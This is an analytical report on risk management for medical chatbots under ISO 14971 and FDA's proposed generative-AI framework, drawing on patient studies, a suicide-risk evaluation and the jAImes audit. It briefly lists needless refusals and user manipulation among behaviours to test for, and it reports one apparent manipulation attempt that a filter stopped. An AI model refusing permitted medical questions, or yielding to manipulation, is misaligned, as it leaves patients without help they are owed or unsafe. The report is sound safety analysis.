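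Despite these objections, foreseeable misuse of a language model includes almost everything the model can do, whereas for a pump it is a short addition to the intended use. The maker's statement of intended use gives little indication of what the model can do.

Searching backward from a model's abilities can reveal hazards that a forward search from its intended purpose could miss. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that explains blood sugar readings to people with diabetes. Given that purpose, the company would list wrong explanations as a hazard. If it started from the model's abilities, it would notice that the model can also translate, read a photograph of an insulin pen and convert units. A traveller might ask it to convert a reading, and a reading of 10 in Britain is 180 in the United States. A conversion error could make a normal result look like an emergency, or hide a real emergency.

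But this search is complete only if the list of abilities is complete. The maker of the lung tool can complete that list by accepting only a few fixed forms of question. The developer of a general chatbot has no complete list of what its model can do, so listing abilities instead of uses still leaves the hazard list incomplete. Onitiu and colleagues present their method as an addition to the existing process. They address makers of products with a medical purpose and leave open what the developers of general models should do.

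### Bounded inputs and outputs

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper describes the same problem in testing. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency recognises that methods developed for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI. Those methods rely on testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs, and the possible range may now be too large for that. Digital Health Insights quotes a related passage that says evaluating "every conceivable input" may be unreasonable.

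Nobody tests every input to ordinary software either. If a dosing formula uses a week of daily blood sugar readings, each a whole number from 40 to 400, the readings alone can combine in about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways (361⁷). Testers instead divide the inputs into groups that the code treats alike, and test a few values from each group and the values at its edges. One test covers readings of 150 and 160 if the same line of code handles both.

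Whether similar inputs get similar treatment matters more than the number of inputs. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report that two people sent chatbots very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care, so a tester who had tried only the second person's message would have recorded a pass.

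A maker can put a bound on the hazard list by limiting the model's outputs. If the model may only choose among ten replies written by clinicians, a single choice can go wrong in at most 90 ways, since each of the ten right replies has nine wrong substitutes. Patients can still type anything, but the maker can work through all 90 cases and judge how bad each mix-up would be. Limiting outputs this way is feasible for the cataract assistant, but not for a product that people value because it will answer anything.

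### Hazards outside the product

The haemorrhage case comes from a randomised study at the University of Oxford with 1,298 members of the British public. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or the NHS website.

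Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

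Roughly a quarter of the cases failed because the model received too little information or misinterpreted it, and about another third failed because participants didn't use the model's answers. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone identified the right level of care 56.3% of the time, while participants with a chatbot did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

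To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the relevant information, and the rest came out later in only seven of those. Several participants mostly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The models also made errors. In one conversation, for example, a model gave a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

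Suppose a man writes that he has had a bad headache since a stressful day at work, but doesn't mention that it reached full strength within seconds. Telling him to rest in a dark room would be dangerous, but an analyst looking for a fault in that answer wouldn't find one, because it is a reasonable response to what he wrote.

ISO 14971 does not confine hazards to the product. It separates the hazard from the hazardous situation, and it requires makers to analyse mistakes by users. But while there are a limited number of ways a nurse can mistype a pump's flow rate, a patient describing her condition to a language model can leave out any fact about herself. The maker has to watch people use the model to learn which facts patients omit, because studying the model alone won't show this.

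In the Oxford study, neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted well how real participants would do. The models usually passed licensing-exam questions on the same conditions, but in several cases they scored above 80% while participants succeeded less than 20% of the time. When GPT-4o played the participants, it chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human figures. Its results per scenario were only weakly related to people's choices of care and unrelated to the conditions they named. MATRIX and many other safety tests rely on simulated patients, so their hazard lists probably under-represent what real patients leave out.

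The participants were not ill, and someone in pain might describe symptoms more carefully or much less carefully. The data date from August to October 2024, so the same gap may not exist with current models.

### What newer tests add

*CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that in Mount Sinai's early 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, the product rated 51.6% of clear emergencies as less urgent than they were, and 64.8% of cases fit for home care as more urgent. The test used 60 written cases, according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. No patients took part, so it can't show whether patients and chatbots now interact better.

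*SymptomAI* (2026) comes closer, because its participants described their own symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five conversational agents. Agents that conducted a full symptom interview before suggesting a diagnosis did substantially better than one that let the user steer, as most general chatbots do. Independent clinicians who read the same dialogues were less accurate than the agents. The researchers relied on participants' own reports to determine the correct diagnoses, so some of those diagnoses may be wrong. Even so, the result suggests that a maker can recover much of the missing information by having the model ask for it.

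*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) also found that structure helped. The study, which was open to Google Health App users, compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two agents that led people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, while safety was similarly high in all three groups. But preparing for an appointment is a low-risk task, so the study provides little evidence about conversations involving chest pain.

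These designs address what the patient tells the model. Controlling what the patient does with the answer is harder, and even experts struggle to use answers well. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with 70.8% accuracy without a model's help and 82.6% with it. When the model's answer came with a citation that seemed to support it, physicians who had been wrong switched to a correct answer 77% of the time instead of 34%. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. A maker would normally add citations as a safeguard, but they raise P2 for wrong answers that look well supported, and patients have less knowledge than physicians with which to resist those answers.

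### Suicide risk, one message at a time

Some hazards appear only across a series of answers. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, looked for one by revealing a person's history gradually. They wrote a statement for each of seven risk factors from a large review, including hopelessness, an earlier suicide attempt and a diagnosis of depression. They then arranged the statements in five random orders to make five fictional clients.

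In July 2025, 43 US therapists and trainees played these clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. They put each statement into their own words, sent one per message, and rated each reply before sending the next message, for a total of 829 rated replies. They recorded whether the model named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the person to seek help, gave a specific contact such as a crisis line, and invited the person to keep talking.

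The model nearly always showed empathy and encouraged the client to find help, but it invited the client to keep talking in only 14% of replies, and less often as the conversation went on. For a message about past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% in the first turn to 0.8% in the seventh. Meanwhile, the odds that the model named the risk rose by 62% roughly every two turns.

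A reviewer who saw only the seventh reply would find sympathy, a recognised risk and advice to seek help, and might well approve it. Judd and colleagues argue that the pattern across replies is the hazard, because someone who has just disclosed an earlier suicide attempt may take the withdrawal as rejection and stop looking for help. A test that puts everything into one message, such as the one in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), cannot detect this pattern.

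Each turn in the study added one more risk factor, so the number of risk factors rose with the length of the conversation. The model might invite fewer replies late in any conversation, and a comparison with harmless conversations of the same length would have shown whether it does. The researchers also tested only one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders, and no one at risk took part. The cause matters less for a hazard list than for a repair, because either way the model is least likely to invite a reply when the conversation contains the most information about the danger.

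Once researchers have described such a pattern, any maker can add it to its hazard list and test for it. But a maker would not have found the pattern by applying guide words to single replies.

### A list that stays valid

A pump's hazard list stays valid until the maker changes the pump or learns something new, but a maker that rents its language model from another company doesn't control when its product changes. The FDA noted in an earlier summary of its approach to generative AI that these products may rely on models "meant to change rapidly and often". According to Crowell & Moring, the agency's discussion paper also mentions changes to prompts, filters, interfaces and the way a system looks up documents.

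Much of the list will still apply when the model changes. A wrong insulin dose is a hazard with any model, though its probability differs. The list needs new rows when the new model can do something the old one couldn't, such as read a photograph, or when it answers immediately where the old one asked a question first.

A maker's best defence against changes to the model is a contract requiring its supplier to keep one version available and give notice before withdrawing it. Covington reports that FDA is asking about such contracts and about technical means of detecting an update. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics suggests rerunning a fixed set of tests every night to catch unannounced changes. These tests can show that answers to known questions have changed, but they don't reveal a new kind of hazard in answers to questions outside the set.

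FDA has also suggested a confidential file in which model developers would describe their models, including any commitment to notify customers of updates. Submitting the file would be voluntary, and the agency recognises that developers have little incentive to disclose much. Onitiu and colleagues point out that many open models would count as "software of unknown provenance" under IEC 62304, the software standard, and that the device maker would have to analyse them. The device maker can't do that well without information from the model's developer.

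Even a version that never changes meets new questions, and a list from the year before may have no row for them.

### Estimating what is missing

A maker cannot list the hazards it has missed, but it can estimate how often they will turn up. The Good-Turing formula, which grew out of wartime codebreaking by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, needs only two counts. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 conversations, sort the hazards they find into types, and see 12 of those types exactly once. Then:

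chance of an unseen type in the next conversation ≈ types seen once / conversations reviewed = 12 / 2,000 = 0.6%

At a million conversations a day, that is about 6,000 conversations a day with a type of hazard that the reviewers have never seen.

This works because each of the 2,000 conversations can be treated as if the reviewers had read it last. They would have found a new type in it only if that type appeared in none of the other 1,999. Twelve types appeared in only one conversation, so if no conversation contains two of them, 12 of the 2,000 would have contained a new type.

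The algebra gives the same answer. Let pᵢ be the share of conversations in which hazard type i occurs. The expected number of types seen exactly once in n conversations is the sum of n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types. Dividing by n leaves:

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Each term is the chance that type i is absent from the first n − 1 conversations and appears in the nth. The sum is the expected number of new types in the nth conversation. When new types are rare, this is close to the chance of seeing at least one. The maker doesn't need to know how many types exist or how common any of them is.

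The estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 such types. If the reviewers also saw six types exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.1% to 1.1%, or 1,000 to 11,000 conversations a day.

The estimate also depends on several assumptions:

- **The sample is random.** The 2,000 conversations must be independent and drawn from the same traffic as the next one. Test prompts and simulated patients don't qualify, so a maker has little suitable data before release.
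- **Reviewers recognise a new hazard when they see it.** If they only tick boxes on the existing list, they will never find a new type, and the estimate will drop to zero because nobody was looking.
- **The types stay fixed.** A maker that files everything under "incorrect advice" will soon have no types seen once. A maker that treats every medicine as a separate type will have hundreds. One workable rule is to count two failures as the same type if the same control would deal with both.
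- **Nothing changes.** After a new model version, the maker has to start counting again.

Even a good estimate doesn't show whether the missing hazards are serious, or whether there are five types or 5,000. Reading more conversations helps only gradually. If reviewers read another 2,000 and again end up with 12 types seen only once, the estimate halves to 0.3%, which is still 3,000 conversations a day.

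### Known and foreseeable hazards

ISO 14971 requires the maker to list known and foreseeable hazards and to reopen the file when a new one appears, so the list does not have to be complete. On this reading, a gap is not a failing, and pump makers' lists have always had gaps too.

That defence of the standard is sound, but it excuses a chatbot's maker less than it might seem. A maker who has calculated the 0.6% can foresee that thousands of conversations a day will contain an unlisted hazard, even without knowing what it will be. The maker could add a row for "hazard of a type not on this list". If one in 40 of these cases led to harm, as in the insulin example, the row's probability of harm would be about one in 6,700 conversations. On the matrix used earlier, that is unacceptable if the harm is death and calls for more controls if it is a serious injury. The one in 40 is a guess, and the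 ISO guidance on machine learning, which leaves out language models, doesn't help to estimate it. Even a poor estimate is useful, though, because the risk gets discussed only if it has a row.

Revising the list is also less useful when the product is heavily used. If it handles a million conversations a day, a hazard that arises in one in 100,000 will occur ten times a day, and about 300 patients will encounter it before a monthly review. Heavy use also makes the hazard easier to find, if someone is reading the conversations.

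A better reply is that the list of harms can be short even if the causes are endless. A chatbot's advice can delay urgent care, lead someone to take the wrong treatment or stop the right one, cause needless treatment, or contribute to self-harm. These entries cover most of the injuries in the earlier examples. STPA already starts by identifying the losses to prevent.

A short list of harms lets the maker measure results without predicting their causes. Bean and colleagues did this by checking whether participants chose the right level of care. They didn't have to list possible failures beforehand because they counted every wrong choice, whether the participant had left out a symptom, the model had misread one or the participant had ignored good advice.

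The short list is less useful for choosing controls. A machine guard can stop a hand from reaching a blade whatever made the hand slip. A chatbot's maker has no comparable barrier at the last step, because the patient acts at home, out of the maker's sight. The maker can prompt a judge model to flag any answer that might delay urgent care, but the judge needs examples of causes to detect that risk in a reply that may look harmless.

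### Testing competencies instead of listing hazards

FDA is considering an approach to generative AI devices that relies less on prediction and resembles medical training. Medical schools test a student's knowledge and skills, watch her work under supervision, and then trust her with new cases, without testing her on every patient she will ever meet. The agency's proposal begins with what it calls benchmarking, a large set of tests on the finished device without patients. Innolitics, which sells help with FDA submissions, lists ten elements.

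| Group | Element | What the tests would look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | Slow escalation as a case develops, false reassurance, too many or too few referrals |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Manipulation by users, drift over many turns, needless refusals |
| Safety | Uncertainty and deferral | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
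| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Numbers | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, impossible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language, overtrust |
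| Generalisability | Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, order of information, long conversations |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy |
| Agentic behaviour | Acting through tools | Unsafe plans, unnoticed tool errors, irreversible steps without a human check |

The maker would then confirm the results in clinical settings. FDA describes five ways to do this, from least to most rigorous: running the device on past patients' inputs, running it alongside real care with its outputs hidden, having trained actors play patients, having clinicians judge real cases, and running a prospective study.

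An examination avoids part of this problem because it needs only a fair sample of cases, and examiners can count failures that nobody predicted. A maker using a hazard list has to think of each failure before testing for it. The traveller who needs a unit conversion might turn up in a test of numbers even if no analyst had imagined the trip.

Passing an exam is weaker evidence about a model than about a doctor. Examiners know from long experience how human skills go together, so they can expect someone who answers well on paper about pneumonia to ask a coughing patient sensible questions. The Oxford results show that this expectation does not hold for language models, at least those from 2024.

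The results also depend on how the examiners set the questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) revisited the ChatGPT Health test, in which the answer had to be one of four letters. It found that accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points when models could converse more naturally, and that forcing a letter caused many of the failures in the cases prone to this problem. In the natural format, models recognised diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, every time. The paper concludes that a test's format changes the behaviour it measures, so someone has to check the format before trusting the score. It does not conclude that natural conversation fixes triage.

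Much of the difficulty therefore shifts to choosing test cases. The withdrawal that Judd and colleagues found falls under communication and robustness in FDA's scheme, but only a test that runs for several turns and counts invitations to continue would reveal it. The gap between models and their users is even harder to detect. Tests that use past inputs or hide the model's outputs can't show whether patients act on good advice, because no patient sees the advice. Trained actors know which symptoms matter to the case, so they may mention what real patients leave out. A prospective study with ordinary patients would show both problems, but FDA doesn't expect to require one for every device.

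Crowell & Moring report that FDA would select from the ten elements according to a device's intended use and risk, since not all of them suit every product. That selection is simple for the cataract assistant, but a general chatbot would need all ten, with cases from every branch of medicine.

Lenz thinks the scheme essentially renames verification and validation, which device makers already do. That seems right, and it means a maker can use competency tests and a hazard list together. The maker could draw some test cases at random from real conversations, have clinicians sort the failures into types, and count the types that appear only once. If that number stays high, the tests are missing hazards too. A shared public examination, which FDA is also considering, would make products easier to compare but couldn't replace this step, because models may have seen the questions in training and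 the questions may look nothing like what a particular product's patients type.

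## Reviewing the remaining risk, approving a version and watching it in use

After listing hazards and choosing controls, a manufacturer must show that the controls work, judge the remaining risk and decide whether to put the version into service. ISO 14971 sets out these steps in order. A team can complete the paperwork for all of them without learning anything about its product, so the table lists the evidence for each step and a sign that the team didn't really do the work.

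| Step | What a language-model team would file | Sign that it was done only on paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verify each control | Proof that the control runs in the release version, and test results showing how much it helps | The tests used an older prompt or a different model |
| Evaluate each residual risk | A new estimate with its upper limit, next to the criterion | Ratings improve after a control is added, with no new data |
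| Weigh benefit where a risk exceeds its criterion | Reasons why more control is impracticable, and data on what patients would do otherwise | The same paragraph about "access to information" for every risk |
| Check for risks the controls created | Rates of needless refusals, delays and false alarms | "None identified" |
| Judge overall residual risk | The sum of the risks, and failures that could raise several at once | "Every risk is acceptable, so the total is acceptable" |
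| Sign the pre-release review | A report naming the exact model, prompts and filters | The signature is dated after the launch |
| Collect information in use | Random audits, complaints and dated decisions about them | A year of use and no change to the file |

### From verified controls to a signature

To verify a filter that catches insulin doses, a team needs a test showing how well it works, for example that it catches nine wrong doses in ten, and a record that it runs on every route to the patient, including voice. The team needs the record as well as the test because a filter can do well in the laboratory but be missing from the product, for example because an engineer switched it off to speed up replies.

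Van Vroonhoven discourages makers from estimating what the risk would be without a control that is always part of the design. A chatbot's maker should probably still test the model's drafts before they are filtered. Otherwise, the maker can't tell whether the filter works well or the model made few errors during the test.

The maker then compares each residual risk with the criteria in its plan. In the insulin example, one conversation in 200,000 causes harm. If that harm is severe low blood sugar, the risk is five times the example criterion of one in a million. The maker has to look for more controls, and may weigh the benefit against the risk only if it finds none that are practicable.

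To do that, it needs to know what patients would do without the chatbot. Suppose that patients who guess a dose suffer severe low blood sugar 20 times in a million, and those who phone a nurse do so once in a million. The chatbot's figure is 5 in a million. If a share g of its users would otherwise guess, it breaks even when:

20g + 1 × (1 − g) = 5, so g = 4/19, or about 21%

If more than 21% would guess, the chatbot prevents more of these episodes than it causes. But people who would otherwise have phoned the nurse still face five times the risk. The maker could narrow the intended use to people who have no nurse to phone, though it would then need a way to keep everyone else from using the chatbot.

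Overall residual risk is harder to evaluate for a chatbot than for most devices, because the same answer filter is often the main control for nearly every row of the hazard list. Van Vroonhoven gives a control that handles two independent risks as a possible reason to find the overall risk unacceptable. Suppose the list has 40 rows, each with a risk of one harm in a million conversations, for a total of one in 25,000. If the filter had been reducing each risk tenfold and an update disables it, the total rises to one in 2,500. A reviewer who assessed the rows one at a time would miss that a single failure can raise all of these risks.

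The maker must also tell users about significant residual risks. This disclosure is separate from information for safety, which consists of instructions to the user. For example, "About one in 5,000 conversations about insulin gives a wrong dose" is a disclosure, while "check when you last injected" is information for safety.

The last step is a signed review. The approval should specify the model version, prompts, filter settings, source documents and interface, so that someone could rebuild the configuration. Approving "the assistant" would be too vague. The signers also have to confirm that the system for collecting information already works, so a plan to set up monitoring after launch is not enough.

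### Releasing in stages

The hazard list should include the entry proposed earlier for types of hazard not already on it, and that entry needs controls like any other. A filter built around known hazards won't do much against others, so the maker has to limit how many patients are exposed to an unknown hazard before somebody notices it.

The maker can begin with shadow running, in which the model drafts answers to real messages but patients still see only the answers from a nurse or the previous version. Clinicians read the drafts and look for anything new. This gives the maker a sample of what patients type, which test prompts can't provide, without a wrong draft harming anyone.

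Shadow running can't reveal hazards that build up over many turns, because the patient's second message responds to what the nurse wrote rather than to the model's answer. It also provides no evidence about P2. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked FDA for examples of when shadow evidence is reliable enough to support a review. A service that explains appointment letters in a single answer might be one, but a therapy chatbot would not.

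The next stage is a small release in which clinicians read every conversation, which the maker then expands. The order matters because a hazard can occur more times before anyone notices it when reviewers read a smaller share of conversations. If they read a random share s and recognise the hazard whenever they see it, it will have occurred 1/s times on average by the time they first find it, including that occurrence. A rarer hazard takes longer to find, but this average stays the same.

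| Stage | Conversations a day | Read by clinicians | Average occurrences up to the first one found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow running | 200 | 200 | 1, and no patient sees it |
| One clinic | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| One region | 5,000 | 500 | 10 |
| Full release | 100,000 | 500 | 200 |

If one in 40 occurrences injures someone, an unlisted hazard that first appears at full release will injure about five people before a reviewer sees it. At the single clinic, it would probably injure nobody before then. Reading 500 conversations a day at five minutes each takes about five clinicians working full shifts, so most makers couldn't keep reviewing a large share of conversations at full scale.

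Small stages mostly reveal common hazards. A month at one clinic yields 6,000 conversations, which gives only a 6% chance of seeing a hazard that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. The maker will discover most of the rare hazards later, at the worse rate in the bottom row.

### Conditions for stopping

Before it has customers who would be disappointed, the maker should write down the conditions under which it would stop the model from answering patients. Some conditions need only one case, such as a suicidal user who gets no crisis contact, or a serious injury that followed a wrong answer. Others depend on the number of cases, and for those the maker can work out in advance how the rule will behave.

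Suppose the maker tolerates one critical failure in 5,000 conversations, reviewers read 500 a day, and the rule is to halt if they find two or more failures in a day. At the tolerated rate, reviewers would find an average of 0.1 failures a day. The chance of finding two or more in a day is about 0.5%, or about one false halt every seven months. If a fault raises the rate to one in 250, they would find an average of two failures a day. The rule would trigger on 59% of days and have a 93% chance of triggering within three days.

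The conditions should also name a person who can stop the service at night without calling a meeting, and state what patients will see when it stops. Stopping the service can also harm patients, for example if someone describing chest pain sees only an error message, so clinicians can write a fixed page of emergency advice to show instead. Rolling back to the previous version usually harms patients less than stopping the service, but it works only if the supplier still offers that version.

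### jAImes, a chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease

The best published example of such monitoring is *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026). The study covers jAImes, a free public chatbot run by the German foundation Parkinson Stiftung, and includes all 2,035 conversations from its first 129 days, November 2025 to March 2026.

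jAImes was much more restricted than a general chatbot. One model, Mistral Small 3.2, wrote answers from a library of 221 documents, and another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, put them into plain language. The instructions prohibited diagnosis, dosing and changes to treatment, and set out a fixed response to emergencies such as suicidal thoughts. Even so, 46% of conversations touched on medication. An outside legal assessment had concluded that jAImes was not a medical device, so the monitoring was voluntary.

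After the 129 days, a separate model, Mistral Medium, assessed every conversation. It rated 1,803 (88.6%) as good, 224 as partly adequate and 8 as inadequate. It also flagged 212 for human attention, and another 12 were added because users had left negative feedback. One researcher reviewed these 224 conversations, which were not the same set as the 224 rated partly adequate, and passed 45 to two neurologists, who confirmed five as critical.

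In three of the five conversations, the user expressed suicidal thoughts. jAImes gave emergency contacts in two of them but did not follow its protocol closely enough. In the third, the user wrote about suicide shortly after a Parkinson's diagnosis, and jAImes gave no crisis contact. In the fourth, the user apparently tried to manipulate the chatbot, and the content filter interrupted the attempt. In the fifth, jAImes gave wrong facts about a clinical trial and its lead investigator's employer.

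The five came only from conversations that the screening or the users had singled out. To find out what both had missed, Lange and colleagues drew a simple random sample of 100 from the 1,803 rated good, and each neurologist read half of it. They found four more critical conversations, all with errors about medicines:

- an inappropriate recommendation of memantine for Parkinson's dementia
- a wrong statement of how long slow-release levodopa works
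- a recommendation of amantadine for tremor, for which it is not a first-line drug
- a levodopa and carbidopa product mislabelled as selegiline

An estimated 4% of conversations rated good are therefore missed failures (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 9.8%). Lange and colleagues warn against combining the five and the four into a single rate, because the five came from a search of all the flags and the four from a sample of about one in 18.

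If the sample's rate of four per cent holds across the 1,803 conversations, the screening may have missed about 72 critical ones, with an interval of roughly 30 to 180. Lange and colleagues describe a miss rate of "a few percent", which is correct as a share of the conversations rated good. As a share of the critical conversations, the miss rate would be far higher, because screening and feedback together found only five.

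Several details make the estimate uncertain. The neurologists read different halves, so nobody can tell how often they would have disagreed, and any error that one of them missed went undetected. The intervals treat conversations as independent, although some may have come from the same person. Human review covered only 224 conversations, but 232 were rated below good, so at least eight of those were in neither the flagged group nor the sample. "Critical" covers both a missed suicide protocol and an investigator's employer, so a maker would need to add severity ratings before using the count in a risk file.

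The monthly share rated good stayed between 86% and 90% throughout, while the sampled medication errors arose between November and February. If a judge model can't detect a kind of error, its ratings will stay steady for as long as the error lasts, so relying on a dashboard of those ratings is risky.

The monitoring also came too late to help the people in those conversations, because the screening ran only once, at the end, and nobody watched live. jAImes was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't contact the user who got no crisis support. They reconsidered the anonymity but kept it because it makes people more willing to disclose stigmatised problems. That choice is defensible, but it makes the automatic emergency response more important, since no human can follow up.

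### Estimating what a filter missed

Any maker can repeat the sampling step. Suppose a filter flags 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and reviewers read 500 of the other 90,000, chosen at random. They find one critical failure. The estimate for the unflagged conversations is:

1/500 × 90,000 = 180 missed failures

One case is thin evidence. The upper 95% limit is the failure rate p at which reviewers would find one failure or none only 2.5% of the time:

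(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ + 500p(1 − p)⁴⁹⁹ = 0.025

This gives p of about 1.1%, or about 1,000 missed failures. The same method gives a lower limit of about five. The one-sided version behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 850. If the reviewers had found nothing, the rule of three would still give an upper limit of 540.

The maker can use this result to estimate what share of critical conversations its filter catches. Suppose reviewers also check a sample of the 10,000 flagged conversations and estimate that 600 of the 10,000 are critical. With an estimated 180 missed, the filter seems to catch 600 of 780 critical conversations, or 77%. If it actually missed 1,000, it catches only 38%. Reporting 77% in the maker's file without the range would therefore overstate how precisely the maker knows the filter's performance.

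Reading more conversations narrows the range, but slowly. If reviewers read 5,000 and found ten failures, the estimate would still be 180, with a range of about 90 to 330. At five minutes per conversation, the reading would take over 400 hours.

The same effort is often better aimed at the worst hazards. If 2,000 of the unflagged conversations mention insulin, reviewers could read 500 of those. If they found no failures, the upper limit on missed insulin failures would be about 12. Lange and colleagues used a simple random sample because they had no earlier evidence about which conversations were riskiest. After finding four medication errors in 100 conversations, they would have good reason to read more conversations about medicines next time, along with a general sample to catch unexpected failures.

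### Why complaints are a poor guide

Many makers rely on complaints because they are cheap to collect. Lange and colleagues cite evidence that passive reporting reveals too little about harm from AI, and some features of chatbots make the problem worse.

A patient can report a wrong answer only if she knows it was wrong, and if she had known, she might not have followed it. Some of the worst affected patients are dead or too ill to complain. The injury also happens later and away from the screen. A doctor who treats a woman for dangerously low blood sugar will ask about food, exercise and insulin, but perhaps not about a chatbot, and the injury looks like an ordinary complication of diabetes. Delayed care is even harder to trace, because the harm comes from something the patient did not do.

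Suppose one harmed patient in five realises the answer was wrong, one in four of those connects it with the injury, and one in ten of those reports it. The maker then hears of only one harm in 200. By the rule of three, a year without a report would be compatible with up to 600 harms.

User ratings have the same weakness. Users of jAImes left feedback in 13% of conversations, and 89% of their individual ratings were positive. Of the five conversations flagged as critical, the one with wrong facts about a trial drew negative feedback. Users can check trial facts such as an investigator's employer more easily than they can check how long a levodopa tablet works.

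In comments to FDA reported by Healthcare Dive, Andrea Downing of the patient group Light Collective said faulty AI devices can cause extra visits, extra tests, confusion and distress, which rarely appear in reporting metrics. Not all of these count as injuries under ISO 14971, but a needless scan or a delayed appointment can lead to one.

The evidence is split between the maker, which has the conversation, and the clinician, who sees the injury. To connect the two, clinics would need to routinely ask patients a question such as "did you ask a chatbot about this?" and have a way to send the answer to the maker. Until then, random audits are a better measure than complaints of how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers, and complaints are mainly useful for finding problems to investigate.

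### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after

In its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring once it is on the market, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The monitoring could include repeating the pre-release tests, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for declining performance. FDA also asks whether software agents could do part of the work.

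The case for the trade starts from the limits of testing. Many AI devices reach the US market based on tests on past data or fixed benchmarks. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA considers that such tests are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing real-world conditions. Innolitics argues that a pre-release study covers one version and one population months before launch, and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. It adds that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory services to these companies and has lobbied for the trade since 2024, but its point about unpredictable failures is sound, since none of the critical failures in jAImes had come up in six months of informal testing.

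jAImes went public without a formal validation study, and Lange and colleagues do not offer their monitoring as a substitute for one. They concede that more systematic testing might have found some of the failures, and that no later finding can undo what happened to the user whose suicidal message got no emergency response. Testing a model with a few dozen suicidal messages before release takes little effort, so it is hard to justify using the public to learn whether an emergency protocol works.

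Manufacturers have mostly argued against additional monitoring duties, most clearly in reply to an earlier FDA request, in 2025, about measuring AI devices in real use. The request drew more than 100 comments, according to Healthcare Dive. The trade group AdvaMed wanted FDA to rely on its existing quality rules and warned that duplicate requirements could harm both safety and innovation. It had already argued that FDA's powers before and after release were sufficient for generative AI, according to *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025). The American College of Radiology disagreed and asked for updated pathways.

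The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves, may not need monitoring after release. This argument is weak for a chatbot, because a locked model can be wrong from its first day and patients' questions change over time. The operators of jAImes kept its models, prompt and documents fixed for the whole study, and the neurologists still found errors.

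Hospitals and doctors mostly want monitoring, but want the makers to do it. The American Hospital Association replied to the earlier request with its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). According to Healthcare Dive, the association asked that manufacturers' duties range from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance, depending on risk, and noted that some rural hospitals lack the staff to monitor AI themselves. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to do the monitoring. Provider groups repeated the argument in October 2026, saying that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation.

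Patients who commented in the earlier round wanted monitoring they could see. One of them, the AI strategist Dan Noyes, called approval "the starting line" and asked for notice when a model changes.

These replies leave open who would enforce the bargain. A regulator can wait for evidence before release, but afterwards it has to withdraw a product that people already use, based on data the maker collected. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that FDA may rely heavily on companies to provide updates. Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers. Lenz also recalls that earlier FDA guidance allowed later data to settle open questions about a device's effectiveness, but says the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice.

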